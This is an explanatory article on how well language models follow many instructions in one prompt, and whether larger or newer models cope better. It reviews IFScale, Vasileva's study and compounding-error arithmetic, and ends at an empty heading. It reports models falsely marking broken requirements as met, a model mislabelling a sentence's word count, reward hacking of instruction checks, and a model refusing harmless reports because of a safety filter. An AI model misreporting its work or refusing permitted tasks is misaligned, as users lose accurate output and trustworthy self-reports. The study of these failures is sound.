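# How language models cope with many instructions and added context in one prompt, and whether larger models cope better

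## What happens when a prompt asks for several things at once

A large language model is a computer program that writes an answer by continuing the text it is given, called the prompt. Many prompts now contain a dozen instructions along with pages of documents. Models that follow any one of these instructions well tend to miss some when given many at once. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how many instructions models miss and whether larger or newer models miss fewer.

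Suppose a council officer pastes in a two-page report on the town's buses and asks why passenger numbers fell last year. The officer adds four requirements: use no more than 30 words, write three bullet points, include the word "timetable", and avoid the word "decline". The model answers:

- A new timetable cut evening buses on four routes.
- Fares rose by a tenth in March, just before the busy summer season.
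- Roadworks closed the main station stop for most of the autumn.

The answer has three bullets, includes "timetable" and avoids "decline", but at 33 words it is over the word limit. It includes no warning about the overrun, so an officer who doesn't count the words will paste it into a newsletter unchanged.

Models are more likely to miss a length requirement than some other kinds. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives success rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on one requirement at a time. The model included a required keyword 98% of the time and avoided a forbidden one 95% of the time. It produced the right bullet points 88% of the time, but kept to a sentence count only 73% of the time.

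The missing admission is realistic too. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models revise research proposals over several turns while keeping to a fixed brief, and asked them to end with a checklist of the brief's requirements. The final checklists from five commercial models included 229 requirements that the proposals had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none. The figures apply only loosely to the bus prompt, because those conversations were longer and another model judged the proposals. That judge was probably too lenient, since people found more than twice as many problems in the items that both rated.

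OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a case in which the prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its opening sentence, which had 11 words. It acknowledged the error only in a separate report, which OpenAI requested afterwards and had trained the model to write honestly.

An instruction is one requirement on the answer that a reader or a program can judge as met or not met; researchers often call it a constraint. The load is how much a prompt requires at once, usually counted as the number of instructions in force, which is four in the bus prompt. Added context is text in the prompt besides the instructions and the question, such as the pasted report, which the model needs because it contains the answer. Added context can also contain a distractor, which is text that does not help with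 the task but can lead the model to a wrong answer or action. For example, a paragraph blaming a strike for falling passenger numbers in the next town would be a distractor if it led the model to mention the strike in the second bullet. Model size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

Test designers also use prompts that ask for several things at once. *LiveBench* (2024) combines a newspaper article, a task such as summarising it, and several randomly chosen instructions.

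### How a model writes its answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes the whole prompt and everything it has written so far, then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends.

Attention is the operation through which earlier text influences the next token. For each position, it assigns weights to the earlier positions, and in the usual design these weights sum to one. The model blends information from those positions in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel in each layer, so it can draw on the forbidden word with one set of weights and the bullet format with another. The model receives the word limit, the bus report and any distractor in it as tokens in a single sequence.

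Every extra page or instruction adds positions that share the same total attention weight, which may explain some of the trouble. A word limit is also difficult because it applies to the finished answer, but the model generates its opening words before there is a total to check.

It is less clear whether thinly spread attention explains dropped instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gong and Zhang trained small models from scratch to say whether each item in a stream matched the item *n* steps back. As *n* grew, the attention weights spread out more, and Gong and Zhang linked the models' limit on this task to that spreading. The result may not apply to commercial models following many instructions in a prompt, since both the models and the task are very different.

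### Two ways to count success

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Suppose the officer sends the prompt three times. The first answer is the one above. The second has the bullets "A new timetable cut evening buses", "Fares rose in March" and "Roadworks closed the station stop". The third is the same as the second except that it opens with "The decline followed a new timetable".

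| Answer | At most 30 words | Three bullets | Has "timetable" | Avoids "decline" | Instructions met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | no (33) | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 4 | no |
| Second | yes (15) | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
| Third | yes (15) | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 | no |

The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that the answers meet, here 10 out of 12, or 83%. The all-satisfied rate is the share of answers that meet every instruction in the prompt, here 1 out of 3, or 33%.

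The two rates are equal when each prompt has only one instruction. With more instructions, the gap depends partly on how the misses are spread across the answers. If both misses above had been in the third answer, the per-instruction rate would still be 83%, but the all-satisfied rate would double to 67%.

Real models differ in just this way. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve instructions and used fixed programs to check the answers. Three of her results, pooled over all those loads:

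| Model | Per-instruction rate | All-satisfied rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Gemini followed slightly fewer individual instructions than Llama but produced a fully compliant answer three times as often. Vasileva attributes such differences to how much a model's failures occur together. Some of Gemini's failures may have clustered because it wrapped its answer in the requested tags only 47% of the time. Without the tags, the programs checked everything it had written, which could cause it to fail several instructions at once.

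A model's score depends at least as much on the kind of instruction as on which rate is reported. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on multi-turn conversations. On requirements that a program can verify, the models averaged a per-instruction rate of 37.5% and an all-satisfied rate of 25.1%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an all-satisfied rate of 48.4%. The same 14 models met 90.6% of looser requirements, counted individually, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope.

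The all-satisfied rate matters most for the council officer, because a newsletter item that breaks the word limit needs editing however good the rest is. Someone who plans to rework the draft anyway may care more about the per-instruction rate.

### Where the measurements began

The early tests date from 2023 and are now dated, although later work still borrows their methods and sometimes their prompts. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test known as IFEval. Because human graders are slow and expensive, and a model acting as judge can be wrong, IFEval uses only instructions that a fixed program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". This rules out instructions like "write with a funny tone".

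"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" tests models on 541 prompts that draw on 25 types of instruction. Each prompt began as a base request with one to three random instructions attached. A model filtered out illogical combinations and varied the wording, and the researchers then edited the results by hand. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts.

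Even an automated check can be wrong. If an instruction specifies the closing phrase and the model puts that phrase in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check that removes such marks, along with the first or last line of an answer. This raised GPT-4's scores by about two points, but the looser check sometimes passes an answer that breaks a word limit.

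Unlike IFEval, which came out a few weeks later, *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds instructions to the same request one at a time, which shows how the rates change as the number of instructions grows. A request for five films becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added instructions. GPT-4 scored 84.7% on both rates with one instruction. With five, its per-instruction rate fell to 72.3% and its all-satisfied rate to 61.9%.

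Many of the FollowBench requests are open-ended, so a model judged those answers. On 100 sampled cases, its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, slightly more often than the human labellers agreed with one another.

Three or five instructions per prompt looks small today. *LIFT* (2026) lists later test sets with up to 20 and up to 40. Tests also reused the same few types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) showed that most models had overfitted to a small set of types, so they did well on those and much less well on new ones. It introduced a replacement test, IFBench, with types that were not in the models' training.

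Several developers' technical reports and the site of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, now use IFBench scores to represent instruction following. The scores don't measure how well an answer serves the request itself. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured this for answers to the same requests with and without added instructions. Quality fell for every model compared when instructions were added, and it fell most among the models that complied best. An answer to the bus question could meet all four instructions and still name the wrong cause, and neither success rate would show the error.

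### What "scaling" can mean

People who ask whether scaling will fix dropped instructions may mean different things by "scaling". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress from larger models, from new techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from "inference-time scaling", which lets a model use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, likewise distinguishes the computation used for a model's initial training from the computation used to run it.

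Here, scaling can mean more parameters, newer training, or more computation per answer. A reasoning model combines the last two, because it is trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the bus example, such a model could draft the bullets, count the words and cut three of them before showing the officer its answer.

These can come apart. Kutomanov recalls a well-known case in which OpenAI trained models further on human demonstrations and ratings. People preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. Training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. (That result concerned which answers people liked, on fairly simple requests, and tells us nothing directly about loads of 20 or 200 instructions.)

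A new commercial model often changes in all of these respects at once, and leading developers seldom publish parameter counts. If this year's model follows more instructions than last year's, researchers can't conclude from that alone that size was the reason. To test the effect of size, they need models from one family that differ in size but little else.

### Three views of the failures

One view is that newer models keep raising the limit. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words. About a year later, the software vendor Arize reran the test and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Another view is that small errors multiply in any model, so even a model with a high success rate on each instruction will give few fully compliant answers when there are enough instructions.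 A third view is that other material in the prompt can mislead larger models more easily. This would be a case of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones.

Some people expect the limit on how many instructions a model can follow to keep rising, while others emphasize that errors multiply as instructions are added. Both groups can accept the same measurements, and both expect a better model to have a higher capacity, meaning the number of instructions it can follow at a given success rate. They disagree about whether progress will make the limit irrelevant for practical prompts or only raise it.

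In its simplest form, the multiplying-errors view also assumes that missing one instruction has little to do with missing another. If instructions interfere with each other, models will fail more often than the separate failure rates predict. Counting instructions would then understate how difficult a prompt is, and the difficulty would also depend on which instructions appear together.

The sharpest conflict is over whether larger models cope better. One test would be to give a small and a large model of the same family the bus report that includes the misleading strike. The larger model should leave the strike out of its answer more often than the small one if size helps in general, and less often if larger models are more easily misled. The test has to keep the report's length constant, because a longer report might make the answers worse through its length alone.

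The views also imply different remedies. A second attempt or a check of the draft should often fix scattered slips. But a model that followed the wrong paragraph may well do so again, so removing that paragraph would help more than asking twice. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompts that researchers built for testing, often with instructions nobody would give in practice, so it is unclear how much of it applies to the council officer.

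## The view that newer models keep raising the limit

On this view, a model drops an instruction because the prompt exceeds what that model can handle, and a later model will handle more. Each model should then follow nearly every instruction up to some limit and begin to fail only past it, and that limit should rise with each generation. If the limit is already in the hundreds or thousands of instructions, the four requirements in the bus prompt are far below it.

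### A business report with 500 required words

Much of the evidence comes from IFScale, a test that Daniel Jaroslawicz and three colleagues at Distyl AI published in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025). They collected business terms from annual reports filed with the US securities regulator, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 500 that they estimated to be hardest for a model to produce. The model must write a professional business report in several sections, and the prompt lists words that the report must contain, with one instruction per word. The lists range from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. Each of 20 models wrote five reports at every list length, with a new random choice of words each time.

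A program searched each report for the exact words, ignoring capitals and formatting. "Accountable" did not count if the prompt asked for "accountability". A model could get full marks by copying out the list, so the researchers' software rejected bare lists, refusals and reports that a judging model rated as incoherent, then reran the prompt.

The score is a per-instruction rate, the share of required words that appear in the report. The table lists this share for six models, with the equivalent average number of words in brackets.

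| Model | 50 required | 100 required | 250 required | 500 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% (50) | 94.8% (95) | 72.9% (182) | 52.7% (264) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
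| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 500 words, with 68.9%. The researchers describe three patterns of decline. In threshold decay, the score stays close to perfect up to 150 words or more and then falls, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models. In linear decay, the score falls more steadily, as it did for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. In exponential decay, the score drops sharply early and levels off at around 7% to 15%, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o.

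The first two shapes aren't sharply distinct. GPT-4.1 lost less than three points between 10 and 100 words, so it had a plateau too. By 250 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already lost 15 points, while o3 had barely declined.

The third shape looks different in word counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked about 40 required words into its report whether the prompt listed 50, 100, 250 or 500, so the share it used fell only because the list grew. No other model in the data comes so close to having a fixed capacity. GPT-4o's count went from about 41 words to 77. But Haiku took between 10 and 12 seconds to write its report at each of those loads, which suggests that the reports were of similar length. Perhaps only about 40 awkward words fit into a business report of the length Haiku tends to write.

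OpenAI's o4-mini results are harder to explain with a fixed capacity. With 250 required words, the model took over seven minutes per report and included about 217 of them. With 500, it took 29 seconds and included only about 172. If it could keep track of 217 words, it should have included at least that many from the longer list, so part of the drop probably came from how little computation it used on the longer prompt. Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 28% of the words when 500 were required, with a standard deviation of 40 points. One nearly complete report and four that each included a tenth of the words would give about the same figures.

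The researchers also compared error rates for the first and last thirds of each list. At light loads, the two rates were similar. At moderate loads, models missed late words more often, and for most of them this bias was greatest at around 150 to 200 words. GPT-4.1 mini missed words from the last third 3.4 times as often as words from the first third when the list had 100 words, but only 1.6 times as often when it had 500. Putting the important instructions first may therefore help at moderate loads, but less once a model is missing words throughout the list. Some ratios are based on very few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to miss late words less often than early ones at 100 words, but it missed only about eight words in total across all five reports at that length.

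Models failed mostly by leaving required words out. With 500 required words, every model omitted words at least four times as often as it used a wrong form, such as "strategic" for "strategy", and for Llama 4 Scout the ratio was 35 to 1. Most reports stayed coherent, except those from o3 and o4-mini, which were short. With 500 required words, o3 produced about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

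Newer and larger models generally did better, as the capacity view predicts, but there were exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude Opus 4 at 500 words, by 52.7% to 44.6%. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, scored 16.2%, slightly more than the older GPT-4o. More computation also helped the same model do better, as o3 rose from 51.6% to 62.8% when the researchers changed its reasoning effort from medium to high.

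### The rerun a year later

Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI models and agents, repeated the test in May 2026. It first checked the old results on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the original prompt and vocabulary and five tries per load. The curves had the same shapes. Scores differed from the published ones by less than three points at light loads and by about ten at 500 words. Arize attributes the ten-point difference to noise. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores at that load varied a lot, but less so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores varied less. The developers planned to retire all three models that June, so the check will be hard to repeat.

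The newer models reached 100% at 500 words, where the three old ones had originally scored between 43% and 69%, so a gap of ten points matters little by comparison. The test no longer showed any difference between the new models, so Arize kept enlarging the vocabulary until it had 10,000 words and the scores began to fall.

Like older models, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed by leaving words out. It began to do so when the list reached about 750 words, and at 2,000 it left out nearly half. The 750-word mark is roughly three times the 200 to 300 words that Arize gives as the old limit, well short of the tenfold gain in Arize's headline. It is still a large improvement on the earlier DeepSeek R1, which missed 13% of the words in a list of 100.

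The other three models failed partly for reasons that have little to do with keeping track of a list:

- Claude Opus 4.7 often returned a refusal in place of a report. Arize thinks a safety filter reacted to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which become more likely as the list grows. Even after Arize had screened such words out of the vocabulary, it had to retry many prompts. In the reports that did come back, the model included about half the words at a load of 5,000.
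- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that it often used its whole output allowance on intermediate reasoning and produced little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 did best, with 99% of the words at loads up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. At very high loads it sometimes broke off and apologised that the full report would not fit within practical response limits.

At the top of the range, at least GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem limited as much by how long an answer they can or will write as by how many instructions they can follow. Few people need a report with 5,000 different required words, which would be as long as a small book.

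The result is based on less evidence than the original study. Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the project cost $209, including trial runs. Arize announced a formal paper with a fuller account of the method, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. No one seems to have rerun the test on the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Arize also has a commercial interest, since its post concludes that the remaining problem for developers is verification and then recommends its own product for evaluating agents. However, Arize released the code and data, and the jump at 500 words is too big for a few unlucky runs to explain.

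### A capacity with a margin of error

Neither version of the test gives a capacity with a margin of error. In October 2026 Kutomanov, an independent researcher, proposed a way to calculate one. Kutomanov's main objection to IFScale is that all the required words have to fit into one coherent report. A longer list therefore makes the report harder to write, and the score combines this difficulty with that of keeping track of more instructions.

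In Kutomanov's own test, the prompt contains a meaningless text of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". The model must copy out the text with the replacements made. One published example has 20 words and two rules, which turn "james" into "hang" and "reign" into "steal". "James" and "reign" each occur five times, so a program can check ten replacements. The new words never occur in the original text, so applying one rule never changes what another requires.

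Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Each of the 2,958 prompts had between one and 256 rules and up to 10,240 words of text, which gave 642,430 replacements to check in total.

The capacity calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right replacement divided by the chance of a wrong one. When 95% of replacements are right, the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.94. Kutomanov fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds start at some level under the lightest load and fall with a longer text, a later position in the answer, a higher share of words to replace, more rules, and a later place in the list for the rule in question.

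GPT-4o mini starts at log-odds of 18.8. Some prompts are harder than others at the same load, so an average of 95% across prompts requires log-odds of about 5.0 in a typical one. The log-odds can therefore fall by 13.8 before the average drops below 95%. Each added rule lowers them, partly because it lengthens the list and partly because of its position in the list, and late rules lower them much more than early ones. The total reduction reaches 13.8 at about the 37th rule.

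The estimated capacity is 36.6 ± 5.4 rules, with the margin reflecting uncertainty in the fitted values. Replacing the stepwise estimates with smooth curves gives 38.1 ± 6.1. Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If every word in the text needs replacing, the capacity falls to about 18 or 19 rules.

Kutomanov describes this as 37 to 38 rules held at 95% correct, which is easy to misread. The paper first defines capacity as the number of rules at which 95% of replacements are correct, but the published figure adds together the effects of all the rules, as though they all applied to one replacement. Kutomanov acknowledges that this is a different quantity. Based on the fitted curves, a model with 37 rules under the lightest load would get far fewer than one in a thousand replacements wrong.

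A prompt with 37 rules also could not match this lightest load, which assumes a short text where replacements are rare. If the rules apply to only one word in sixteen, 37 rules need a text of about 600 words. The figure works better as an index for comparing models than as the number of rules a user can safely give.

Kutomanov has measured only one model, so we can't yet use the method to tell whether capacity is rising. That measurement cost about $6 at list prices. Kutomanov estimates that the same procedure would cost about $3,800 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,500 for GPT-6 Astra, mainly because these models can write much longer answers and their tokens cost more.

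The data do help to separate two kinds of failure. In about a third of the answers, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. The odds of this rose steeply with the length of the text and the share of words to replace, but once Kutomanov had allowed for those two factors, they did not depend on the number of rules. A researcher who only counted errors as the prompts grew could easily mistake this failure for a limit on how many instructions the model can follow.

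### What the rising limit applies to

The rerun supports the prediction that the limit rises, at least for lists of words. It can't show that size was the reason, because Arize compared successive commercial models rather than different sizes within one family. More reasoning effort may account for some of the gain, as it did for o3 in IFScale.

A more serious problem is that instructions to include listed words are unusually easy to follow in large numbers. The model can take the words in turn, and once a word is in the report, nothing that comes later undoes it. By contrast, every added word counts against the word limit in the bus prompt, and the ban on "decline" applies to every sentence of the answer. A prompt with 500 listed words is in some ways closer to one long instruction, "use everything on this list", than to 500 separate demands.

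A single model's capacity can therefore look very different from one test to another. Kutomanov put GPT-4o mini's limit at 37 or 38 rules, but in IFScale the model included 94% of the listed words when there were 10 and 66% when there were 50. Models can handle far fewer instructions when the instructions are of mixed kinds. Even the strongest of the 15 models Vasileva tested, which included GPT-5.5, followed all seven instructions in a prompt less than half the time.

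Arize calls the word lists a proxy and says its result doesn't prove that models follow as many instructions of other kinds. It still tells developers that they can now put very long, detailed instructions into the files that guide AI agents and expect the model to follow them. That seems reasonable for instructions that each apply at one point in the work, such as including a particular section, but the word lists give little support for extending it to rules that have to hold throughout.

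*LIFT* provides some better evidence, using more varied instructions and attaching them to particular sections of a document. The test keeps the number of instructions in one section fixed and adds more elsewhere. With each increase, the success rate in the fixed section fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model, but by only 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and hardly at all for Kimi K3. The strongest models seem able to ignore instructions that don't concern the text they are writing. That doesn't help when all the instructions apply to the same passage, as in the bus prompt.

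How success is measured also matters with this many instructions. GPT-5.5's 99% at 5,000 words is a per-instruction rate, so the average report lacked about 50 required words. Someone who needed every word would have had to reject nearly all of those reports.

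## The view that small errors multiply as instructions are added

According to the multiplying-errors view, each added instruction gives a model another chance to make a mistake, so the model can fail on a prompt that doesn't exceed any limit on what it can keep track of.

### The arithmetic

If a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows two with probability *p* × *p*. Each further instruction multiplies this by *p*, so the model follows all *k* instructions with probability *p*^*k*. Half the answers comply fully when *p*^*k* = 0.5, which gives *k* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

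| Per-instruction rate | All 4 met | All 10 met | All 50 met | Load at which half the answers comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 8% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time can therefore take about 13 instructions before most of its answers contain an error, compared with 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. When the rate is high, this number is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles it. Even a small improvement from 99% to 99.5% raises it from 69 to 138. If nine in ten answers must be free of errors, the 99% model can take only about ten instructions.

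*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for tasks with many steps. It argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow even while the length of task a model can complete is growing fast. The formula is also consistent with a rise in the number of instructions models can follow. If a new model makes errors a tenth as often as the old one, it should be able to follow about ten times as many instructions.

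GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions like the four in the bus prompt are 98%, 95%, 88% and 73%, using the rate for sentence counts in place of one for word limits. Multiplying these rates gives a rough forecast that 60% of answers will follow all four instructions, so the council officer should expect to edit about two answers in five.

That forecast depends on the failures being independent. *Odds Law* (2026) gives bounds that hold without that assumption, for any process that succeeds only if every part does. The chance of complete success is at most the lowest of the separate success rates, and at least one minus the sum of the failure rates. For the bus prompt, the range is 54% to 73%. The top applies if the failures always occur in the same answers, and the bottom if no answer has more than one failure.

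These forecasts also use rates for single instructions, which may not hold when the prompt contains others. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding tasks, even the best models scored below 90% with one instruction, and most advanced models fell below 50% with three or more. *SWE-IF* attributes the drop to multiplication. But if the rate for each instruction stayed the same, a model that scored 90% with one instruction would score 73% with three, and only a model that started below 79% would fall under 50%. Either most of the models started well below the best, or their rates fell as instructions were added.

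Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn falls in long tasks. They gave models a table of common words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half the runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Earlier mistakes seem to have caused some of the later ones, because accuracy dropped further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation.

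### From one to twelve instructions

Vasileva measured how the rate changes as instructions are added and whether failures are independent. For each prompt, a program chose a topic, drew one to 12 instructions from 36 types and shuffled them. One example is a request for a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The program discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy. These made up about a third of its draws at four instructions and 98% at 12, so the prompts with the most instructions came from a narrower range of combinations.

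Averaged over the 15 models, the per-instruction rate closely followed the curve 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of instructions. Each added instruction therefore reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the curve to results for one to eight instructions, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight instructions, models met about 41% of them on average, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight. With 12 instructions, 1.4% of answers met them all.

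In Vasileva's fitted curve, the all-satisfied rate falls by about 31% with each added instruction until it nears a tiny floor. She calls this collapse a phase transition, but the term suggests a sudden break, which the curve doesn't have.

The average hides large differences between models. The last column gives the smallest load at which fewer than half of a model's answers complied fully.

| Model | Rate with 1 instruction | Rate with 4 | Rate with 8 | Below half at |
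|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 48.5% | 40.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 1 |

For 12 of the 15 models, the last column would be three or less. For most of these models, a limit of two or three mainly reflects hard instructions, rather than difficulty following several at once. Models failed about 30% of instructions even when given only one. When the sole instruction was to state the answer's own word count, only 22% of answers across all models did so correctly. A model that follows 65% of single instructions will follow both of two instructions only 42% of the time, even if the second doesn't make the first harder.

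GPT-5.5, by contrast, could have taken about 43 instructions before half its answers failed if its success rate per instruction had stayed at 98.4%. It got to only seven, because that rate had fallen to 83.8% by then. Small errors did multiply, but the rise in the error rate per instruction caused most of the decline.

Some of the decline may come from the limit on answer length. Most models could write only 4,096 tokens per answer, including any reasoning they wrote out. Vasileva gave Claude Opus 4.7 a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second.

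Compliance also fell faster for some types of instruction than for others. For structural instructions, such as a set number of words, sentences or paragraphs, it fell by about 7% of its starting rate with each added instruction, compared with less than 4% for lexical instructions, which concern particular words and letters. Every model produced the right number of sentences when that was the only instruction, but the average rate across all numbers of instructions was 54%. The equivalent drop was from 98% to 80% for required words and from 98% to 90% for a forbidden word.

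Vasileva explains this by comparing strict scoring with partial credit. An answer of 48 words fails an instruction to write exactly 50, but it earns 0.96 in partial credit. Compliance tended to fall fastest for instructions with a large gap between the two scores. The models seem to have understood these instructions and come close to meeting them, then lost precision as other demands were added. In the bus prompt, the model would be most likely to miss the word limit as the officer adds requirements.

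This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Models have to avoid a forbidden word throughout the answer, yet they followed that instruction almost as well when others were added. Perhaps it requires little tracking because most short essays wouldn't contain the word anyway. The ban on a letter was hard even on its own, at 47%, and got no harder as instructions were added. Of the genuine violations, 71% occurred in the first fifth of the answer, so models mostly failed early or not at all.

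The programs that checked the answers also made some mistakes. When Vasileva audited failures on an instruction to list items in a logically implied order, about 27% of the sampled answers had the right order in a format the program couldn't read. Such errors lower the starting rate but aren't evidence about the effect of load. Other errors favoured the models. In 82% of the cases where a model passed the instruction to include code blocks, the blocks were empty.

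### Why 41% to the eighth power is not 5.7%

Vasileva describes the all-satisfied rate as approximately the product of the per-instruction rates. The figures for eight instructions don't seem to fit this description. With a per-instruction rate of 41%, the product would be 0.08%, but the measured all-satisfied rate was 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

Most of this discrepancy, measured as a ratio, comes from averaging the models' unequal rates before multiplying. GPT-5.5's rate at this load was 80.2%, which gives 17% when raised to the eighth power. Grok 4.1's was 40.3%, which gives less than 0.1%. Calculating this for each of the 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. The mean rate of 41% describes a typical model reasonably well, but nearly all the fully compliant answers come from models far above the mean.

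Some instructions are much easier than others, but this doesn't explain the rest if the instructions are independent random draws. Some prompts get several easy instructions and others several hard ones, but the products still average out to the mean rate raised to the eighth power. Differences in difficulty would raise that average only if easy instructions tended to appear in the same prompt, which Vasileva's filter for impossible combinations may have caused to some extent.

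A more likely cause is that failures cluster in the same answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal fails most instructions at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the answer tags, which can also fail several instructions at once. These four models met between 12% and 30% of instructions at a load of eight. If their failures had clustered completely, their all-satisfied rates would have been just as high and would have added six points to the average all-satisfied rate across all 15 models, which is more than the gap of about four points to be explained.

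GPT-5.5 also complied fully more often than multiplying its per-instruction rate would predict. With six instructions, it followed 85.8% of them on average, which multiplies out to full compliance in 40% of answers, but at least half of its answers complied fully.

Vasileva found that failures are nearly independent. She measured how failures were correlated for 601 pairs of instruction types, on a scale where zero means the failures are unrelated and one means the two instructions always fail together. The mean was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations had mechanical causes. For example, an instruction to write a set number of sentences and one to make their first letters spell a word had a correlation of 0.50, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

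But for each pair, Vasileva took the median across the models. The median keeps a few weak models from distorting the result, but it would also barely reflect strong clustering in four of the 15 models. Small correlations also matter when there are many of them, and eight instructions make 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes, would predict an all-satisfied rate of about 24% for GPT-5.5 instead of 17%.

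So pairs of instructions seem nearly independent in a typical model, but assuming independence seems a poor way to calculate how many answers will be perfect across a mixed group. The near-independence of pairs still supports Vasileva's main practical conclusion that no way of pairing instructions avoids the decline. In her tests of remedies, planning first gained nothing, and retries or self-correction gained only one or two instructions.

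Raising the single-instruction rate of 70.7% to the eighth power gives 6.2%, very close to the measured 5.7%, but only because two errors cancel. Ignoring the fall in the rate as instructions are added makes the estimate too high, while ignoring the clustering and the differences between models makes it too low.

*ComplexIF* also tests this view, using up to three instructions spread over a conversation. With three instructions, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one, whether their single-instruction success rate was 16% or 41%. If errors were independent, a model that started at 16% would have kept under 3% of that rate, and one that started at 41% would have kept 17%. The models may have done better than this because the instructions in one task share some of its difficulty. Task selection may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong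 model had solved at least once in eight tries, which would tend to exclude combinations of instructions that clash.

Failures can be much less independent in other settings. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also asked models that process images to pick out objects that met several conditions. The correlation between failures was 0.89 on that task, compared with 0.017 for the text instructions in the same version. A model that misreads the picture will get many of the conditions wrong at once.

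### Predicting how a longer prompt will fail

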